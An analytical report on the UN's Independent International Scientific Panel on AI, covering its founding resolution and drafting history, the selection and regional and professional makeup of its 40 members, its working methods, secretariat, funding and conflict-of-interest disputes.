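# The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: design, membership and early operation

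## What the General Assembly created and why

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the Panel) is a body of 40 experts within the United Nations. Once a year it summarises, for all governments, what existing research shows about the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, but it may not tell governments what to do about them. The General Assembly, the UN body in which every Member State has one vote, created the Panel on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325 (the founding resolution). It appointed the members in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments or employers.

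### From an advisory group to a resolution

The proposal for the panel came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023 to work out how countries might govern the technology together. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). The group's final report, published on 19 September 2024, made seven recommendations, the first of which was to create a scientific panel.

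*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, repeatedly makes two complaints. The first is that companies with expensive AI laboratories know far more about the technology than most governments do, and that fundamental research has been moving into those companies, where financial interests may steer it. The second is that countries are unequally represented in AI governance. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, mostly in the global South, belonged to none.

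The Advisory Body proposed a panel of 30 to 50 members with an initial life of three to five years, which would not necessarily do its own research. Besides an annual report, the panel would produce ad hoc reports on new risks and quarterly digests on how AI could serve the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The Advisory Body cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, as precedents, but advised against copying either directly. Negotiators kept much of this outline but dropped the quarterly digests.

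On 22 September 2024, three days after the report, Member States adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. In paragraph 56, they promised a scientific panel "with balanced geographic representation" and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (reproduced in ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*). They left the panel's size, selection and reporting lines for later. In November 2024, the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead the talks on those questions (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Artificial Intelligence*).

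### The mandate, clause by clause

Paragraph 1(a) of the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the Panel's core mandate, which is to issue scientific assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". The Panel has no mandate to run experiments or commission studies, so if nobody has studied a question, or only companies hold the data, it can only point out the gap. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the two ambassadors' first outline, would have given the Panel a wider role that included scanning the horizon for new developments and starting "targeted research on capacity-building gaps".

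The Panel presents its assessments in one annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means the report gives evidence that bears on a policy choice without saying which choice to make. For instance, the Panel could report how well a safety test predicts failures in use, but could not recommend that governments make the test compulsory.

The Panel may also issue thematic briefs, which are shorter assessments of one subject, whenever it sees a need. Read literally, the General Assembly's resolution makes these briefs part of the annual report, but the UN's *FAQ* treats them as separate publications.

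Under paragraph 1(e), the Panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attend. The agenda includes safe AI systems, human rights, open-source software, and the shortage of computing power and skills in developing countries. The Dialogue has no power to regulate. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Two Co-Chairs write a summary of each meeting, and the Co-Chairs of the second must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance.

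Up to twice a year, the Panel's Co-Chairs, whom the members elect from among themselves, also update the General Assembly directly on the Panel's work and "hear views". Governments can complain or make suggestions at these sessions, but the resolution does not oblige the Panel to act on them.

The preamble limits the activities of both the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. This limit is hard to apply because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. During the talks, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that such a limit could exclude many dual-use systems that matter for human rights. The Assembly supplied no test for these cases, so the Panel has to decide which systems it can cover.

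Under paragraph 12, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Panel therefore does not expire automatically, but it is not guaranteed to continue unchanged. The review will fall roughly halfway through the first members' term.

### What changed between the drafts

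Talks opened on 17 January 2025, and by 17 July the two ambassadors had issued an outline, a first full text (the "zero draft") and four revisions, according to the timetable in the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The table follows three points through the drafts. Its entries for the zero draft and the first revision are based on two summaries by CADE, a civil society project that tracked the talks, titled *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* and *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

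| Text (2025) | Who chooses the members | Reporting line | Review in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | Findings go to the Global Dialogue | Required |
| Rev1, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members; governments elect half the committee and the Secretary-General names the rest | Two reports a year to a new "Plenary on AI" under the Assembly | Required |
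| Rev2, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends a closed list of 40; the Assembly appoints them | One update a year to the Assembly | Required |
| Rev3, 24 June | As in rev2, with at most two members per nationality | Up to two updates a year | Optional |
| Rev4, 17 July | As in rev3, but the cap applies to affiliation instead of nationality | Up to two updates a year, from the Co-Chairs | Optional |
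| Adopted text, 26 August | As in rev4, but the cap applies to both | Up to two updates a year, from the Co-Chairs | Optional |

The biggest change came in rev2, when the ambassadors removed the appointment committee and the Plenary on AI, which would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. They also inserted the word "non-prescriptive", as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes. Global Partners Digital called the draft a "clear regression" because it would give states control over appointments. It reported in the same article that the developing countries' bloc, which wanted states to have more control, could not support the draft either.

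The ambassadors made several concessions in rev3, which the UN published on 24 June. It allowed the second yearly update, working groups and informal consultation of outside experts. It also required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the 4 June text had only encouraged.

In their *Letter from the co-facilitators* (2025), Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández called rev4 the final draft and put it under a silence procedure, meaning that it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. Yet the resolution that the Assembly adopted more than five weeks later differs from rev4, including on nominations. Under rev2 and rev3, the Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to nominations from Member States "and other nominations". The UN text of 17 July had no such instruction. The adopted resolution restores it for Member States alone, which gives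 governments a slightly stronger position in the selection than they had under rev2 and rev3.

### The dispute over independence

Much of this redrafting reflects one argument over how closely governments should be involved with the Panel. Tony Oweke, who now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, took part in it as a negotiator for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Keeping technology companies at a distance was much less contentious, and governments also wanted to limit the UN's own staff to a supporting role.

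Oweke was a party to the dispute, and the G77's own statements show that it first asked for much more than a tenuous link. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) of 19 February, the bloc called for a governance model "akin to the IPCC" and for power to commission studies where knowledge was missing. Its next *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), from 14 March, more bluntly called for government representatives to form a plenary, Member States to elect the bureau that ran the Panel, and independent scientists to staff the working groups. The bloc "strongly" rejected a selection committee. Oweke's milder phrase probably describes the bloc's later position, once the plenary was out of reach.

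The G77 argued that assessments need political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, and that legitimacy requires a defined role for states. By contrast, when the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark's delegate said on behalf of the European Union that the EU had consistently prioritised the Panel's scientific independence, according to the UN account of the meeting. The EU repeated this priority in its statement to the first Global Dialogue, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, calling it "critical" that the Panel work free of external pressure. Whether the EU was right to resist the G77's structure depends on whether the greater risk is that governments will ignore findings they had no part in shaping, or that scientists and the public will distrust findings that governments have handled.

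The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its official record, but the disagreement continued. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered the same day, the G77 joined the consensus but warned others not to mistake its flexibility for a retreat from its core priorities. It repeated its wish for meaningful participation in nominations and for "a strong intergovernmental framework". The 2027 review is an obvious occasion for it to ask for both.

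### The climate and biodiversity panels as models

The IPCC and IPBES are close to what the G77 had in mind. As Oweke describes them, each has a plenary of all member states that sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest and on how reports are produced. Governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Experts assess the evidence and write the text. The process is slow. An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES cycle about three.

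The Panel has one year to produce each report and has no plenary. The founding resolution does not specify who should write the Panel's procedures. According to Oweke, this is because governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs became responsible for writing the procedures. Governments do not approve the Panel's reports. The UN's FAQ states that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The resolution has no such sentence, but the Assembly gave nobody the power to approve the reports.

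This arrangement lets the Panel work faster, which matters because findings about AI can be out of date within months. It also means the experts don't have to negotiate their wording with officials. At the IPCC, those negotiations have become harder as climate change has grown more politicised.

Because governments do not approve the Panel's reports, they have less of a stake in them. A government that dislikes a report can truthfully say it never agreed to it, whereas it cannot easily disown an IPCC summary that it has approved. Scientific checking may also suffer. Oweke points out that the older panels' long cycles leave time for extensive review of drafts, and that the Panel's thematic briefs get less scrutiny than its annual reports. Governments cannot edit a report, but they still have some influence because they nominate candidates, appoint the members and can reopen the terms of reference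 in 2027.

During the talks, three scholars associated with Oxford University proposed a way to combine government approval with a yearly report. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a council of 40 states that the General Assembly would elect for three-year terms. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would draft the annual report, drawing on four working groups. The council would then approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Any state could attach a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would also take two-thirds of the council, or 27 states. The proposal was based partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, where a board of 35 states approves updates to safety standards. Morse and colleagues expected state-backed reports to get more publicity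 and have more effect on policy.

Under the two-thirds rule, a single state could not have blocked a report, as it can under a consensus rule, but a large bloc could have rewritten one. If seats on the council had mirrored UN membership, the G77's 134 countries would have held about 28 of the 40, just enough to amend the experts' text on their own. Countries that objected to any channel for government influence were unlikely to accept that. The closest the negotiators came to such a council was the Plenary on AI in rev1. It would have elected half of the appointment committee and given the Panel input on its work, but CADE's summary of the draft mentions no power to approve or amend reports. The ambassadors dropped the Plenary less than three weeks later.

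A separate assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. It covers a narrower subject than the Panel does, namely general-purpose AI and the risks that arise at the frontier of its capabilities. Its writers have full discretion over the content, and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on drafts but do not approve them. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope further, partly to complement the Panel. Yoshua Bengio became Co-Chair of the Panel a month later.

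## How the 40 members were chosen and who they are

The General Assembly left most of the choice to the Secretary-General. In paragraph 3 of the founding resolution, it asked him to publish criteria, open applications to all and recommend 40 people for governments to appoint. He had to select for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. He also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to nominations from Member States.

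The only hard limits are that no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation and that UN employees cannot serve. The Assembly reserved no seats for any region, did not define "balance" and did not rank the criteria, so the Secretary-General could decide how to weigh a stronger publication record against a wider spread of countries.

### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

The UN took applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Under its *Open Call for Candidates*, individuals applied in English by completing an online form and emailing a CV of at most three pages. They also had to disclose any conflicts of interest. The call covered expertise in AI itself, from machine learning methods to safety; applied AI in areas such as health and agriculture; and related fields such as ethics, international law and the assessment of AI's impacts. The post is unpaid, which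 probably suits people whose main employer allows outside work, as universities often do.

Anyone could apply without a government's backing, but at least one government added its own check. In Algeria, which has no nationals on the Panel, the higher education ministry wanted to validate applications before they went to the UN. The University of Jijel's *Call for applications* mentions seven applications per regional conference and ten for the national research directorate. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* set researchers a 20 October deadline for this "national validation step".

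More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the candidates went through an "independent review" by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency; UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture; and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The review was not independent of the UN itself, because all three organisations belong to the UN system. They also supply staff to the Panel's secretariat, Guterres told reporters in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*.

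According to the UN's FAQ, reviewers first assessed every candidate's expertise, and the UN then chose the 40 by considering that expertise together with discipline, geography, gender, level of development and nominations from Member States. When he and Guterres announced the list, Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, said the UN had chosen people for globally recognised expertise and had also considered geography and gender (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*).

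These accounts do not explain how the UN chose 40 members from 2,600 people. The UN has published the criteria, an overview of the application questions, the total number of applications, and the members' names and short biographies. Its open call, FAQ and announcements do not include scores, weights for the criteria, a shortlist or the names of individual reviewers. They also do not break down the applicants by region, gender or employer, or identify the members whom governments nominated. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the need for balance, or a government's support, outweighed a higher rating. The UN has good reasons to keep rejected applicants' scores private, but it could publish the weights and regional totals without embarrassing anyone.

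### The vote in the General Assembly

Guterres submitted his list on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly approved it eight days later in a recorded vote that the United States had requested. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not record a position. The panel members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

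The US delegation objected mainly to the Panel's mandate. Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the organisation to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* identifies her as Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission. It reports that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that the Trump administration was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel.

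The objection about regulation is weak because the Panel cannot make or recommend rules. As for authoritarian influence, China and Russia together have three of the 40 members, too few to control the Panel by numbers alone, though they could have influence in other ways. The complaint about the selection is the strongest of the three. The UN can point to an open call, published criteria and a review by three organisations. These show that it had a procedure, but they do not let governments check how the UN applied it.

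In the UN's account of the meeting, no other delegation repeated this complaint. The G77 had always wanted a transparent selection, but it supported the list, recognised the Secretary-General's efforts to represent regions broadly and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Mexico's representative praised the "solid balance" of the appointments.

Ukraine supported the Panel and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it, but it expressed "serious reservations" about one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom it described as Russia's nominee. Its representative said that his close links with Russian institutions, "including managing a leading State-owned bank", raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The biography in the United Nations' *Panel Members* describes a narrower role at the bank, Sberbank, where Neznamov is Managing Director of Human-Centric AI but does not run the bank itself.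 He also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov without voting against the other 39.

### Gender, nationality and region

The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. The balance varies by region, with women holding eight of the 12 seats for Africa and for Latin America and the Caribbean combined, but only three of the ten for Asia-Pacific. The Panel's first report, the Preliminary Report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), lists 37 nationalities among the members. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most that the founding resolution allows, and 34 other countries have one each.

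The UN sorts its Member States into five regional groups for elections and appointments. Türkiye participates in both the Asia-Pacific group and the Western European and other States group, but the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* explains that it counts only in the Western group for elections. The United States formally belongs to no group, but the UN also treats it as part of the Western group for elections. The table follows these rules, and its last column gives the number of seats each group would hold if seats were proportional to its share of the UN's membership.

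| Regional group | Member States | Share of UN membership | Panel members | Share of Panel | Proportional number of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 28% | 8 | 20% | 11.2 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 28% | 10 | 25% | 11.2 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 12% | 3 | 7.5% | 4.8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17% | 4 | 10% | 6.8 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15% | 15 | 37.5% | 6.0 |

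The Western group has two and a half times its proportional number of seats, and every other group has fewer than its share. Latin America and the Caribbean is furthest below, with a little under 60% of a proportional allocation. Moving Türkiye to Asia-Pacific would make little difference, giving the Western group 14 seats and Asia-Pacific 11.

Allocating seats by each region's share of UN membership is only one possible standard, and the Assembly did not adopt it. That standard gives San Marino the same weight as India. Measured by population, Asia-Pacific is the most underrepresented region, with more than half of the world's people but a quarter of the Panel. Allocating seats by where AI researchers work would probably favour richer countries. Without regional figures for the 2,600 applicants, it is impossible to tell whether the Western group did well because more of its citizens applied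 or because the UN selected them at a higher rate.

### Where the members work

The Panel looks even more Western when members are counted by workplace rather than nationality. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, used public information to work out where each member is based and found more than half in Europe and North America, including nine in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. By his count, switching from nationality to workplace reduces the number of countries represented from 37 to 26 and the number of members from Africa from eight to three.

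The UN's biographies identify four of the five African members who work outside Africa. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at Princeton University, Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich and Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso at the University of Luxembourg. The fifth is probably Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde, chief executive of a company called CoastGIS, whose biography gives no location. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who is Ethiopian, works in Kenya. Vukosi Marivate and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende work at universities in their own countries, South Africa and Uganda.

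Some members from developing countries in other regions have also moved abroad. Hoda Heidari of Iran teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis teaches at Washington University in St. Louis, both in the United States.

The caps in the founding resolution do not prevent this, because they apply to nationality and affiliation, not country of work. A limit of two members per country of work would have excluded seven of the nine people in the United States. The affiliation cap may have affected the selection at Princeton, which employs both Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia, and at ETH Zürich, where El-Assady and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are both professors.

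How much this matters depends on the purpose of geographical balance. One purpose is to include people who understand how AI affects poorer countries, and researchers who have emigrated often do. Kherroubi Garcia argues that they keep their identities when they move and that experience of more than one country enriches their work. Bissyandé, for instance, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But if the aim is also to strengthen institutions in countries with little AI research, a member at Makerere University in Uganda contributes more than one at Princeton. The Assembly asked for candidates from "varying levels of technological development", which could fit either aim.

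### Disciplines and employers

The UN describes the members' backgrounds under three headings, but does not say how many members fall under each: core technical AI; applied AI, safety and infrastructure; and AI policy, ethics and impact. Kherroubi Garcia found a "clear bias towards computer science and engineering". He counted eight members from other fields: two in physics and one each in philosophy, environmental sciences, psychology, English, law and medicine.

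The physicists are Melahat Bilge Demirköz of Türkiye, who studies radiation in space, and Román Orús of Spain, who works on quantum computing and AI. Mark Coeckelbergh of Belgium is a philosopher of technology. Bilal Mateen of Pakistan trained as a physician and is now Chief AI Officer at PATH, a global health organisation. Sonia Livingstone of the United Kingdom studies children's rights online, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

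The computer scientists work on different subjects. Schölkopf studies how machines can infer cause and effect, Anna Korhonen of Finland works on language, and Juho Kim of South Korea researches how people interact with AI. Lior Rokach of Israel applies machine learning to cybersecurity and healthcare. Carlos Coello Coello of Mexico designs optimisation algorithms inspired by biology.

Social science is much less well represented, even though the Panel must assess AI's effects on societies and the open call asked for expertise in AI's economic impact. The member with the clearest link to economics is Leslie Teo, a former chief economist of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. He now leads the development of SEA-LION, a large language model for Southeast Asia. None of the UN's biographies describes a specialist in labour markets. The Panel may informally consult outside experts on such subjects,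 but they would not have a member's say over the final text.

About two-thirds of the members work mainly at universities. Oweke counts four who hold their primary positions at large US technology companies, but does not name them. The UN's biographies point to these four:

- Joëlle Barral of France, at Google DeepMind. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN’s AI panel* gives her title as senior director for research and engineering.
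- Maximilian Nickel of Germany, a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese of Italy, Chief Scientist at Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford University.
- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia, who leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.

Savarese is the least certain match for Oweke's description among the four because he has two posts, but no other member fits it better. None of the biographies mentions a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

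Oweke doubts that the Panel can keep these members free of their employers' influence, and notes that some of the companies have been accused of suppressing employees' unfavourable research. But people who work at AI companies can help close the knowledge gap that worried the Advisory Body, if they are free to share what they know.

Counting only US technology companies also leaves out other commercial interests. Neznamov holds a post at Sberbank, and Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm. Jian Wang of China founded Alibaba Cloud, though he has directed Zhejiang Lab since 2023. Some members are also close to governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works at CSIRO, Australia's national science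 agency.

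## How the Panel works, who staffs and funds it, and how independent it is

The General Assembly left the Panel to work out its own methods, and the members had four months to do so before the first Global Dialogue. They first met online on 3 March 2026, in a session that Guterres addressed (the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). At that meeting they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as Co-Chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, received the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and is Co-President of the AI safety organisation LawZero. Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler.

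The Panel does not seem to have elected any Vice-Chairs, although the founding resolution allows for them. The membership list in the Preliminary Report marks only the two Co-Chairs, and the UN's FAQ mentions no other officers.

Most of what outsiders know about the Panel's methods comes from a briefing that Bengio and Ressa gave the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. An automatic transcript appears in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). There appears to have been no second briefing by early December.

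### From seven working groups to one report

The members first agreed on seven themes that they considered most relevant to policy, and formed a working group for each:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
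- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and joined the one where they thought they could contribute most. In each group, a volunteer facilitator kept the work on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Bengio said facilitators had no extra say over the content. Any member could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

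In April the Panel met in person for three days in Madrid and discussed the report's structure and scope. The members also created a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. The group met weekly, and any member could join. By then most members had two or three meetings a week. The Panel held more than 60 virtual meetings in about three months, according to its Preliminary Report. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had roughly a month to argue over the findings.

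Open meetings make it harder for a few members to settle the text in private, but they probably give more influence to people with time to attend. The members are unpaid, and nearly all have other jobs.

The Panel's report seems to have had no formal outside review. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up "a mechanism for consultations" with experts beyond its own members, which suggests that none existed in June. The Panel will have more time for this before its next annual report, which is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page.

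The Panel doesn't appear to have published rules of procedure either. At the briefing, the United Kingdom's representative asked whether the Panel would publish its methodology and how members had shared the drafting with non-members. The Co-Chairs said that drafting was collective but did not say whether the Panel would publish its methodology.

### Consensus without a veto

In the report's disclaimer, the Panel describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. In Madrid, the members had discussed what would happen if one of them objected to a finding strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the final text and approve or reject it. If anyone rejected it, the Panel would still publish the report but note the rejection at the end. According to Bengio, nobody did.

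This rule stops a single member, or a government pressuring that member, from blocking a report. But readers may never learn where the experts disagree, because a member who accepts most of the report but thinks one finding is wrong has little reason to reject all of it. Ressa told the Assembly that members could register that they did not support a particular wording and that this dissent "stays visible". It may be visible to other members, but the Preliminary Report names no dissenters. Bengio said that the Panel sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, but he did not say how large a majority that was.

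Ressa warned governments that consensus pushes a text towards the centre, and that they would be receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She meant that members had more worries than they could agree to publish. That is plausible, but a consensus rule can also remove hopeful claims. Ressa described a debate that ran "from risks to opportunities", in which members from developing countries pressed for attention to the opportunities. Unless the Panel shows which claims it dropped, governments cannot tell whether the report understates the risks, the benefits, or both.

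A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised this approach in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the Panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus. They want it to publish its threshold for consensus, set out competing views on contested questions, and use standard terms for how confident it is in each finding. The Panel could do all of this without governments' agreement.

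### The Secretariat

According to Oweke, governments did not want ODET to run the Panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on the UN bodies in the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which have their own AI expertise. ODET nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, and other UN bodies supply some of its staff. The table counts the 21 people listed in the Preliminary Report.

| Role | People | Where they come from |
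|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1 | Amandeep Gill, the head of ODET |
| Coordination and support | 3 | ODET |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | ODET |
| Communications | 3 | ODET |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), the UN human rights office (2), the UN Industrial Development Organization (1), the Department of Peace Operations (1) |

Governments got the wider expertise they wanted, but not a secretariat outside ODET. ODET, Gill's office, helped review candidates for the Panel and now organises the members' work, handles their publicity and raises their money.

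The three drafters from the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, answer to the Panel on the content and language of their drafts and to the university on administrative matters. They must still keep to the Secretariat's timetable and share their text, which probably means that ODET can see drafts before publication.

The report describes no similar arrangement for the nine rapporteurs, although some of their employers have a stake in the subject. UNESCO, for instance, has its own recommendation on the ethics of AI, and the Panel might assess how effective this and other instruments are.

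The UN's FAQ describes the Secretariat's role as "enabling" and says it does not direct the scientific work. There is no public evidence that it has done so. But Tucker and colleagues argue that ODET has its own policy mandate and that the UN should put a clear barrier between the office and the Panel's scientific work.

The Preliminary Report, for example, describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. This view is reasonable, and the members may have reached it entirely on their own. But it favours the organisation whose staff supported the drafting, and readers have no record of the discussion that led to it.

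### Who pays

The Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It called for support "within existing resources", meaning without new money from the UN's regular budget, and allowed voluntary contributions if they are made public.

Existing resources were not enough to support the Panel's work. At the end of the Preliminary Report, the Secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, for financial and in-kind help. It says the Panel could not have done its job without them. The Secretariat does not give amounts, separate cash from in-kind help, or mention any conditions. For example, Spain's contribution may have included hosting the Madrid meeting, but the list doesn't show this.

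The Panel will need more money. Bengio told the Assembly that further meetings in person would be "vital", and asked governments to keep funding them. It is awkward for the Co-Chairs to ask for support from governments whose interests their findings may affect. Having many small donors would reduce the risk of influence, because the Panel could keep working if any one of them withdrew. It has four donors, and the amounts they gave have not been published, so outsiders can't tell how much it depends on each.

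Tucker and colleagues object that naming donors does not manage the donors' influence, though they state that the missing details are not evidence of capture. They also find it awkward that the Panel depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth while warning about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies. They propose that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link one government's money to a particular report.

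The article lists its authors' and publisher's interests. Virginia Dignum belonged to the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, the authors' laboratory receives European Union grants, and the publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### Conflicts of interest

Paragraph 2 of the founding resolution requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. Members serve as UN "experts on mission", a status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. In that capacity, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source.

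The promise covers direct orders, which are probably not the main danger, because an employee of an AI company knows without being told which findings would hurt the company. Disclosure is meant to address this kind of conflict, but it works only if someone reviews the disclosures and can act on them.

At the June briefing, the European Union's representative noted that many members have ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest in practice. She also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal deliberations. Pakistan made a similar point about large technology companies.

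Ressa replied that interest in the Panel's work is healthy and that the Panel distinguishes it from interference. She said the safeguards include ongoing disclosures by members, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents. She added that members raise concerns about undue influence with one another.

These measures address the question about access fairly well, but they do not cover what happens after a member declares a conflict. Ressa did not say who reviews the declarations, or whether a member must withdraw when the Panel discusses that member's employer. The public cannot check either point, because the Panel has not published individual declarations.

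Other international bodies handle disclosure in different ways. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues favour full publication, a standing committee and rules on when members must withdraw. If Panel members object to publishing their finances, the IPCC's approach would at least have someone other than the member concerned judge the conflict.

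The Assembly could also have restricted industry membership. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, by Morse and colleagues, would have excluded people with direct industry ties from the main expert committee but allowed up to three in each working group. The Panel could then have drawn on industry knowledge without giving company employees a say over the final report. Instead, its members from companies have the same rights as its other members.

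In September 2026 the dispute moved from the members' employers to their funders. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, the companies are OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The article appeared four days after the Panel published its first thematic brief, which examined a security breach by OpenAI's agents.

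A shared funder is a weaker link to a company than a salary from it. The strength of that link depends largely on whether the funder still has a financial stake in the company. An investor gains when the company does well, while a charity that once gave it a grant may gain nothing. Neither kind of tie would show that the funder had changed a finding. That would take separate evidence, such as a deleted passage or a member who took part in a decision despite a conflict. An acknowledged conflict could also range from an interest the member had properly declared to one that distorted the Panel's work. The UN could narrow these possibilities by publishing the members' declarations and the terms of each donation.

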